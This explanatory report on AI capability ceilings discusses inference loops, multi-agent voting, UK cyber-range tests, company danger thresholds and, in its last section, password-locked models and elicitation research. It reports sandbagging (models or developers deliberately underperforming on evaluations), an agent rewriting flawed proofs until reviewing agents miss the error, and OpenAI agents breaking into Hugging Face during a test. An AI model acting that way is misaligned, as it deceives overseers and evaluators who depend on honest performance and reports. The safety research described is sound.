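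The loop uses the most computation when generating many long chains of reasoning to find a few good answers. MIRI's count would also exclude this step, as it excludes the generation of other synthetic data. A developer could use 10^25 operations on reasoning, keep the best thousandth of the results and train on those with little computation, perhaps in rounds too small to need approval. The EU would count the reasoning, but Ord points out that its duties begin only when a company puts the model on the European market. A company could improve the model through many private rounds before then.

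Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for the loop are in place. Generating text is getting cheaper. Developers are also building models smaller than the standard recipe for efficient training suggests, by a further 42% each year, and training them on more text to compensate. But smaller models also cost companies less to run for customers, so the trend would look the same whether or not anyone was using the loop.

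Figures for training compute don't settle it either. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That is consistent with both the loop and ordinary reinforcement learning. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI trained o3 on the output of many runs of o1, which would be one round of the loop. To detect repeated rounds, an inspector would need a developer's internal records of which model wrote the training data, how much reasoning it used, and how well each successor performed with reasoning turned off.

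## The million-step experiment: systems that outperform their component models

Longer reasoning improves what one copy of a model can do. A developer can also connect many copies, or give a model tools and checks, without training anything new. If the resulting system can do things that the model can't, a ceiling on the model's abilities does not limit the system's.

The most extreme example comes from the AI lab of Cognizant, an IT services company. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small commercial model complete a puzzle of over a million moves without error. Leading models working alone made mistakes within a few hundred moves.

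### One move per copy

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first one, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Reasoning models that write out the whole solution usually succeed with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves). Beyond that, their success rate falls to zero.

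Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, and had each copy make only one move. Each copy received the rules, a method for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next copy. No copy received the rest of the history, so a long record of past moves could not degrade its answer.

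For every move, the software counted each of the model's answers as a vote and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other answer. It also discarded answers that had the wrong format or ran past 750 tokens, because the model made far more mistakes when it rambled. The system got all 1,048,575 moves right.

### Why a lead of three or four votes is enough

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 moves in a row without an error, but its chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves of the puzzle is 0.99^1,048,575, or about 10^−4577.

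Now add voting. Each vote is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The new sequence ends with the right answer k votes ahead. The losing sequence has k more wrong votes than right ones and its partner has k more right ones, so the losing sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely. Every losing sequence has a partner like this, so the same ratio holds overall:

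chance of a wrong move / chance of a right move = ((1 − p) / p)^k

At 99% accuracy, (1 − p)/p is 0.01/0.99, or 1/99. With a lead of three votes, about one move in 970,000 goes wrong. The puzzle has slightly more moves than that, so the system should make 1.08 mistakes on average, and its chance of making none is e^−1.08, or 34%. Requiring a lead of four votes makes mistakes another 99 times rarer and raises the chance of a perfect run to 99%.

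| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move at 99% accuracy | Expected mistakes | Chance of a perfect run | Same, at 99.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | about 10,500 | 10^−4577 | 10^−456 |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | 107 | 10^−46 | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 1.1 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | over 99.99% |

The actual model made a mistake roughly once in a thousand answers, so a lead of three was enough. Extra reliability takes few additional votes. At 99% accuracy, going from a lead of three to a lead of four raises the average number of votes per move from 3.1 to 4.1. A puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead of only six.

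Without voting, a model that gets 99% of moves right has an even chance of completing 69 moves. When the winning answer must lead by four votes, the system has an even chance of completing 67 million, about a million times as many. On a task like this, an inspector who measured how long the model could work before failing would learn almost nothing about how long the system could.

### What people supplied

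The prompt told each copy to solve the puzzle by moving the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn and making the only other legal move in between. People also decided that each step would be one move. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program could follow the same instructions. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan reliably, not whether they can think of one.

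In a smaller experiment that went a little further, copies of the same model split multiplication problems into simpler ones by themselves, and voted on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But there are well-known ways to break up a multiplication, and nobody has shown that voting works as well for planning a research project.

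Voting also needs mistakes to be independent. If the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, more votes make the result worse. Suppose that on one move the model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. If an answer must lead by four votes to win, the right answer wins only 16% of the time, so one such move would cut the chance of a perfect run from 99% to 16%.

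The experiment came close to this at move 10,241, which took 18 rounds of voting. In the sample answers that Meyerson and colleagues published, the copies that got the move wrong had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end. They treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. An earlier check had found no shared mistakes between two runs of 10,000 sample moves, but each run probably contained only ten or twenty mistakes, too few to reveal a rare problem like this one.

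Adding copies of a model may not help much when they share such habits. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. In some teams, that number stops growing even as more agents join.

### Tasks that divide well and tasks that don't

Most work is less orderly than moving disks. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They organised the teams in four ways, such as having agents work separately or putting one in charge, and tried to give teams and single agents the same computing budget. The table shows each team's result as a percentage change from the single agent's score.

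| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Using a command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the tasks and types of team, the average change was −0.3%. Teams gained in financial analysis by dividing the work, since one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In Minecraft, each action depends on the one before. A single agent could craft a wall in three turns, but a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the materials, though both were already easy to see.

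Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Low scores could therefore mislead inspectors, because a low-scoring model looks safest but may gain the most from teamwork. The small differences in the table are unreliable because the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per setup. Kim and colleagues' fitted formula explains about 37% of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicts the best way to organise the agents 87% of the time.

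Several later studies suggest that teams of agents often win simply by using more compute. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave teams and single agents the same number of tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. The single agents did as well or better. A team with two to three times the compute only tied with a single agent in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026). *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that teams building web applications use their tokens most efficiently with about eight agents.

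These results are hard to reconcile with a million perfect moves. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) argues that the two sides make different assumptions about memory. The case for single agents assumes that a model handles a long text as well as a short one. In practice, models often make more mistakes as the text gets longer. A fresh copy of the model avoids this problem but may lose information when it takes over from the previous one.

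Anchan and Sen illustrate the trade-off with an agent checking a ledger, using invented but plausible numbers. A single agent's chance of error rises from about 1% on the first entry to 19% on the hundredth. Each handover to a fresh copy adds a 2% chance of failure. One agent would check 100 entries without a mistake about once in 49,000 attempts, while twenty copies checking five entries each would succeed 16% of the time. For a ledger of only five entries, there would be no reason to hand over.

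They then tested the idea on a real model with a similar bookkeeping task. They measured the two kinds of error separately and used the results to predict that fresh copies would start to do better at about ten entries. The copies did better at all three lengths tested, which were 20, 50 and 100 entries. The test covered only one model and one task, but it explains why dividing up the Hanoi puzzle helped so much.

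How people divide the work matters too. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which six automatic methods of organising agents mostly did worse than asking one model several times. But on a task with a lot of text, dividing the work in a way an expert designed raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. An inspector who tested GPT-5 with a standard scaffold would have missed much of what an expert could get from it.

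### Research mathematics by teams of agents

Google DeepMind's *AI co-mathematician* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of a team of AIs on difficult work. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro pursue several lines of investigation at once, while other copies review the results. Epoch AI tested the system on the hardest tier of FrontierMath without letting the system's developers see the problems. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Epoch AI's usual scaffold.

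The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of teamwork, because the system also had its own tools and no limit on tokens. That matters much less to a regulator than to a researcher. A ceiling of 30% on this test would have allowed the model but banned the system built from it.

The system can also hide errors, a problem that voting on disks avoids. When an agent can't repair a flawed proof, it sometimes keeps rewriting the proof until the reviewing agents no longer notice the flaw. Software that checks proofs line by line removes this problem and has become common in mathematics.

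In December 2026, a Google DeepMind system called Cogentic used a team of agents to prove part of a famous prediction in number theory. Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but in some larger number systems this fails. If we allow √−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how such failures are distributed, with a separate prediction for each odd prime.

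Mathematicians proved the case of the prime 3 in 1971 but made little progress on the case of 5 for the next 55 years, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). Cogentic proved the case of 5 for one large family of number systems in a 191-page paper, and a proof checker confirmed the main theorems. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the agents ran on an internal version of Gemini 4 and that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them.

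The proof shows that a team can keep a very long argument consistent, but it doesn't show how much the team added, because Google DeepMind hasn't published what Gemini 4 can do on this problem alone. Teams of weaker models can also do original work. Google (2026) reports that teams using Gemini 3.7 Flash, from its faster and cheaper line, solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science.

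### Early estimates of gains without retraining

Researchers had measured improvements of this kind before agent teams became common. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published results for tools, prompts, scaffolds and similar techniques. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. Most techniques helped more than a fivefold increase would have, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase.

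| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20× on facts and arithmetic | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9× on many tests | none | 10× |
| An agent that searches for solutions and learns from failed attempts | over 10× on programming | none | about 80× |
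| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26× on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |

With a twentyfold gain, a model trained at MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations would perform some tasks like one trained with 2 × 10^25. Most of these gains apply only to particular kinds of task, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate because they were relying on other people's experiments. Thinking step by step has since become standard. As with longer reasoning, a new limit therefore only has to leave room for techniques that testers haven't tried.

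### Capping the model or the system

Meyerson and colleagues think systems of small models could be safer than one very capable model. Each copy has a narrow job and little information, so people can audit it more easily, and copies have less opportunity to work together against their users. This is an argument for capping individual models but not systems, since such a cap would push developers towards these designs. But narrow jobs also remove a safeguard, because a copy given only one step of a cyberattack may not be able to recognize the attack and refuse.

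*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that a group of agents can break safety limits even when every model in it is aligned, and that safety rules should therefore apply to the whole system. A regulator could test whole systems, which would measure danger better than testing individual models. This is practical when a company sells a finished product, such as a mathematics assistant, but much harder when users assemble the system themselves. Twenty approved models can form 4,845 different teams of four, before counting the different ways to organise each team.

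There may not even be anyone to ask for approval. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think general intelligence could first appear in a network of weaker agents that belong to different companies and hire one another for tasks. They suggest monitoring what groups of agents can routinely do that no single member can. Such monitoring might reveal a dangerous system, but only after the system had started working.

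Inspectors can predict the abilities of some systems. Meyerson and colleagues measured the model's error rate on sample moves and used the voting formula to choose the required lead before they ran the full puzzle. An inspector could do the same for a harmful task that people already know how to divide into steps, but would find it hard to know which ways of dividing tasks people will discover later.

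Inspectors could apply a limit on running compute, like the one in Aguirre's proposal, to any arrangement of agents without understanding how it works. The studies that gave teams and single agents equal compute support this approach, because they suggest that much of a team's advantage comes from using more compute. But an efficient system would stay under a limit high enough for ordinary business.

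Such a system can need very little compute, as the Hanoi puzzle shows. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of gpt-4.1-mini, so this estimate uses the open model gpt-oss-20b, which Meyerson and colleagues expected to be even cheaper. It uses about 3.6 billion parameters per token. At 1,500 tokens per vote and six votes per move, the whole puzzle would take about 7 × 10^19 operations, or 19 hours on one H100 at full speed. That is less than a ten-millionth of the 10^27 operations that Aguirre would allow.

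The remaining option is to cap models at a lower level to leave room for whatever people build around them. Davidson and colleagues call this a "safety buffer". Developers would apply protective measures before a model reached the level that testers considered dangerous. A 20-fold buffer would lower a training limit of 10^24 operations to 5 × 10^22. The buffer partly overlaps with the margin for longer reasoning, because choosing the best of 100 answers also uses more inference compute, so a regulator shouldn't simply multiply the two.

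A buffer is the easiest of these measures to apply in advance, and it is probably adequate for techniques that improve a model by a factor of 5 or 20, but it can't cover every system. A system that samples a 99% accurate model until one answer leads by four votes makes about one mistake in 100 million moves, and nobody knows how much training a single model would need to match that. If people can divide a harmful task into reliable steps, no reduction in the training limit is clearly enough, and inspectors would have to test whether a system can do that task.

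## The UK cyber range tests: a ceiling drawn at dangerous abilities

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests of this kind for cyberattacks. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and has an AI agent try to break into them without help. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range in every completed run.

Leading developers already act on lines drawn at such abilities, called dangerous-capability thresholds, and a government could turn one of them into a ceiling.

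### Every completed run against the hardest network

The hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI designed it with input from the National Cyber Security Centre, followed many standard defensive practices and had experts review the design. AISI had deliberately left a weak route in earlier ranges but did not do so in this one, so a model had to discover its own way to compromise the network and carry out the whole attack.

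| Model | Released | Result | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | failed every attempt | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 runs | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher than 78%.

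Several conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking, were off. No security team watched the network or responded. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, although the models had no login details. But the models also had no internet access, and AISI believes they can probably do more than the range showed.

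Testing without safeguards is right for a ceiling, because the question is whether the model should exist at all, and anyone who stole the weights could try to remove the safeguards. The product that customers use is less dangerous than these tests suggest, because it has safeguards.

The missing security team is a more serious gap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports separate tests in which the model averaged 100% success at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. So the model's abilities are uneven even within hacking, and Zero Energy didn't measure evasion, the ability that hardly improved. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened (very well-protected) targets, while AISI and OpenAI both describe successes against hardened targets. The tests used different systems, so both findings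 can be true, but a law that used the word "hardened" would have to define it.

### OpenAI's "Critical" line in practice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It is also Critical if, given only a high-level goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". AISI thinks its results support the Critical rating, particularly on the second condition.

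When a model crosses this line, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In practice, this worked as a conditional pause rather than a ceiling, and OpenAI lifted it in less than a month.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models involved appeared to have crossed the Critical line, although OpenAI rated its models High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, then in development, after a few days of testing. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements.

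OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

Whether that judgement was right depends on OpenAI's safeguards, which are good but imperfect. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model. They aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors conversations and restricts the most advanced features to approved users, so the real risk should be lower. But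 all of these protections require OpenAI to keep control of the model, whereas a ceiling would have prevented it from being built.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI tracks AI abilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers similar abilities and adds nuclear and radiological weapons and an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had formal thresholds for weapons and AI research but not for cyberattacks, which Anthropic was still investigating.

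| Company | One of its thresholds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | a halt until safeguards meet a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind | can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at a similar cost | stronger security, and a safety case before outside release or high-risk internal use |
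| Anthropic, May 2025 to February 2026 | can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | stronger security and a case that misalignment risks are acceptable, with a pause if the company couldn't comply |

Google DeepMind doesn't require the safety case for further development, so a model can cross the line and keep improving. When it decides whether to release a model that could be misused, it considers whether other companies' public models are as capable and less well protected. If they are, its own release adds less risk. That reasoning is sound for any single release, but it lets the least careful company lower the standard for the rest.

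Anthropic once had the clearest commitment to stop. Its original policy, which PC Gamer quotes, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the same commitment and dates the policy's new version to 24 February 2026. That version dropped the unilateral pledge to pause. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

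The replacement relies more on disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports with external review, a safety roadmap and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

The executive's argument is against one company stopping alone. It doesn't apply to a law or treaty that binds every developer and, if anything, supports one. Still, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight companies, including Anthropic, that have conditions for halting development. Anthropic's example shows that such a condition is worth little when the company that wrote it can delete it.

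### Comparing dangerous abilities with inputs

A binding version would fix that problem, but it would still have different strengths and weaknesses from a limit on training compute.

| Test for a good line | Training-compute limit | Dangerous-capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors apply it before the system exists? | yes, from the developer's plans | no, they need at least a partly trained model |
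| Does it track danger? | roughly, and less well as algorithms improve | closely, for the dangers on the list |
| Is it hard to evade? | fairly, if inspectors can find the chips | only if testers are independent and can bring out the model's full ability |
| Does it spare harmless tools? | small ones | most, except those that share a dangerous skill |

Thresholds for particular abilities suit uneven systems because they don't average across abilities or require anyone to decide whether a system counts as human-level. A model that could break into well-protected networks would cross the cyber threshold even if it remembered nothing from one day to the next, misread clocks and ran a shop into debt.

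But dangerous and harmless skills are hard to separate in cybersecurity. Network defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers, so OpenAI gives approved defenders wider access. Finding flaws also draws on general programming skill, so a strict cyber ceiling would probably hold back ordinary coding tools too.

Danger also depends on the target. If defenders used AI to find and repair most of the flaws in their systems, a model of the same ability could do less harm. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. A cyber ceiling could therefore rise as defences improve, much as Carlsmith's sweet spot widens. This is less true of biological weapons, because protecting a population from a new virus takes far longer than updating software.

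A list of dangers can only include those that someone has thought of. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria, including that testers can measure it. That is sensible for a company that has to run tests, though it excludes dangers that people foresee but can't yet measure. OpenAI has no tracked threshold for manipulation, while Google DeepMind does. A compute limit would hold back unlisted dangers as well as listed ones, as long as they needed a large training run.

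### How quickly a model can cross the line

The greatest weakness of a tested threshold is that models may go from safely below it to well above it in one generation. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved Zero Energy, but two months later its successor solved it every time. The AI Security Institute notes that the older model might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, but the change is still large. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it was only in April that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

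This can happen even when individual skills improve gradually. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time completes the attack 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Tests of separate skills would show a moderate gain, while the model would go from almost always failing the whole attack to usually completing it. Irregular's results fit this pattern, since GPT-5.6 Sol already did well on many separate tasks.

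Inspectors could respond by setting the ceiling lower. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, which warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. A government could make such an alert binding and stop further scaling when any model beats a weakly defended network. That rule would have stopped scaling in April, about five months before a model appeared that could beat the hardened network. Such a margin is useful, but its length depends on the pace of progress, and the rule would also have banned systems that posed little threat to well-protected companies.

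Testing partway through training would also help, and Google DeepMind assesses various checkpoints of its models. But much of a model's skill as an agent comes from post-training, so an early checkpoint may look harmless.

Tests also become obsolete. AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost about $2,000, which is very little compared with the cost of training. The shortage is of people who can build the next test before a model makes the current one useless.

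### Compute first, tests second

Heim and Koessler's filter uses the two kinds of line in sequence. Inspectors use a compute threshold to choose which models to test, and the results determine what happens to those models. The threshold can be fairly low, because a harmless model that exceeds it only has to take some tests. It also spares inspectors from testing thousands of small models.

The filter's main risk is that it misses a dangerous model. By McCandlish's figures, a filter at 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. A filter at 10^25 would catch more of them, but it would become less effective as algorithms improved, as would MIRI's limit. Regulators would have to keep lowering the filter, which is easier than lowering the threshold for a ban because the additional models would only have to be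 tested.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* goes further and would give an international project a monopoly on certain training. The monopoly would cover runs that exceed a compute threshold and aim at AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or produce another potentially catastrophic technology such as engineered pathogens. Companies could carry out any other training run, however large.

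| Training run | Below the compute threshold | Above it |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at cancer screening | allowed | allowed |
| Aimed at automating AI research | allowed | international project only |

The proposal has two possible forms. In the stricter one, a company needs permission for every run above the threshold. Regulators grant it only if they trust the company, it accepts oversight, and it agrees not to try to improve the automation of AI research. In the looser one, nobody needs permission, but building a large model that meaningfully improves such automation is illegal. Forethought also wants governments to subsidise AI that helps people cope with rapid change, for example by forecasting or finding agreements that benefit both sides of a dispute.

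A ceiling drawn at dangerous abilities could let companies keep most of their business, so they would have less reason to cheat. Few companies can afford training runs above a high threshold, so international supervisors could work inside each company and test its models throughout training. Forethought also acknowledges a serious gap, since someone might fine-tune an allowed model to give it forbidden abilities.

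One commenter doubted that anyone could draw a bright line around AI that can do AI research. Forethought compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which work even though they can't list every kind of fraud in advance. The comparison is weaker for a ceiling because a court can punish a fraudster and order repayment years later, but if it takes years to decide that a model was illegal, people will have been using or copying it in the meantime. Of the two forms, only the permission system addresses this problem.

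Requiring both conditions also makes the ceiling vulnerable to better algorithms, because the rule stops applying once developers can train a model that is strong at AI research below the compute threshold. A government could instead ban models that meet either condition, as Aguirre's tiers partly do. The compute ban would then cover dangers that nobody had listed, and the ability ban would cover efficient models. Some large but harmless models would also become illegal, though officials could exempt them individually, as MIRI's draft allows.

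### A ceiling on AI research ability

Forethought focuses on AI research because it expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can do all of it. On this view, a human-level system is dangerous because it can quickly produce a superhuman one. A ceiling on general ability would ban a system that matched experts at law, medicine and architecture but was useless at machine learning, even though that system couldn't build its own successor. It might also permit a brilliant AI researcher that was poor at negotiation, like the model that falls below Plan A's 95% mark. A ceiling on AI research ability would permit the first system and ban the second.

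The case is weaker for other dangers. A model doesn't need to improve itself to help someone make a virus or attack a power grid, so governments would still need separate limits for biology and cyberattacks. The ceiling might also remove AI help with safety research, which is the main benefit of stopping near human level. Much of that research uses the same skills as making AI more capable, such as designing experiments and training models. Restricting where such systems may run, for example to monitored laboratories on approved projects, would preserve some of that help. Plan A goes partway by keeping AI systems that are strong at AI research out of public release.

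Measuring the ability is harder than deciding that it matters. Either of two indicators is enough to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. One is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The other is making improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for example four weeks, and keeping up that pace for several months. If "several" meant six, OpenAI would make about six such improvements before it met the second indicator.

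*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* similarly calculates that about three years of progress could accumulate first. It also objects that nobody has defined a generational improvement, and that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed no outside evaluators for this danger. Anthropic used a twofold acceleration instead of a fivefold one.

OpenAI's own figures suggest how far along this scale it may be. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026). If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, the company would have 4.1 times the labour of its staff alone. Under the AI Futures Project's rule that speed rises with the square root of the number of coders, research would be about twice as fast. That would already meet a twofold threshold, while a fivefold threshold would require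 24 agent-workdays per human workday. This estimate is crude because nobody knows what an agent's workday is worth, and research also needs computing power for experiments. Still, it shows how much depends on a number that only the company can observe.

The critique would replace OpenAI's threshold with a halt when an independent body finds that a model's 50% time horizon on METR's tasks exceeds two months. This is much easier to check. Two working months are about 8.7 working weeks, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about one working week, so the best models are roughly three doublings away. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, they would reach the limit in about August 2027. But the limit would depend on METR's uncertain figures for how long the tasks take people, and a long time horizon on software tasks doesn't prove that a model can choose good research questions.

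Forethought's restriction on the aim of a training run doesn't require measuring the finished model. Inspectors could apply it in advance by reading the developer's plans and looking at the training tasks. But a company can build a model that speeds up AI research without aiming to, since a model trained to write business software also writes training code. A rule that covered only deliberate attempts would allow such a model, and extending it to any model that meaningfully speeds up AI research would ban most of the coding agents that companies now sell.

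Inspectors would therefore still have to test large coding models for research ability and set a level above which a model would be illegal. Developers would want their models to be as useful as possible to paying customers but to seem mediocre on that test.

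## Password-locked models: abilities that evaluations fail to bring out

A model can seem less capable on a test than it really is, even when its developer is honest. If it succeeds at a task, testers know that it can do the task, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. A test score is therefore a lower bound on ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it regards any one-time measurement as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A legal ceiling needs an upper bound, which is much harder to establish.

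Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers measure and what the model can do. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between versions of a model for some agent tasks.

### Reasons for a low score

The simplest reason an evaluation fails to bring out an ability is a poor prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions language models that gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated. Poor tools have a similar effect, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games showed.

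Testers may also give a model too little room to reason or too few attempts at each task. They can fix both problems by spending more on compute.

Further training is harder to arrange. Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it for a task, while an outside tester may only be able to send it prompts.

Finally, a model may perform below its ability on an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to look weak, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from inspectors. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, with training that suppresses a dangerous ability without removing it. A future model might also underperform deliberately to serve its own goals.

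Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits an ability if it does a task well when asked, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt that tells the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not, because it supplies the ability. By this definition, testers can hardly ever prove that a model lacks an ability, since they might have missed the right prompt.

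### Hiding an ability behind a password

To measure an elicitation gap, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. Fabien Roger, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described a way to make one in the post *Password-locked models*. The developer trains a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase see a weak model, but the developer can add the phrase and see what they missed.

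Greenblatt and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of password-locked models in 2024, after Roger's trials on small models. They trained models with about seven billion parameters to imitate weaker ones, usually with one billion, unless the prompt contained the password. On competition mathematics, a locked model solved roughly 3% of the problems without the password and 46% with it.

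Prompts didn't close this gap. Greenblatt and colleagues tried up to ten worked examples, two common tricks for getting past refusals, and guesses at the password. Only phrases very close to the real password helped.

They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without using the password.

| Task | Problems | Result of training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | a handful of examples recovered most of the hidden ability |
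| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | the same |
| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | quick improvement, but never up to the score with the password |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | a few hundred examples recovered most of it |

On tasks with long answers, training on one example was often enough to unlock the hidden ability. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so each example probably teaches the model much less. Training on mathematics also unlocked programming, and vice versa, even when each subject had its own password.

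One of the method's two important failures occurred when the training examples came from a weaker model. The locked model overtook the weaker one but often stayed well below its own true ability. Testers of the world's best model have this problem because they have no better model to provide examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on answers from an earlier Claude, so the results may have been too low.

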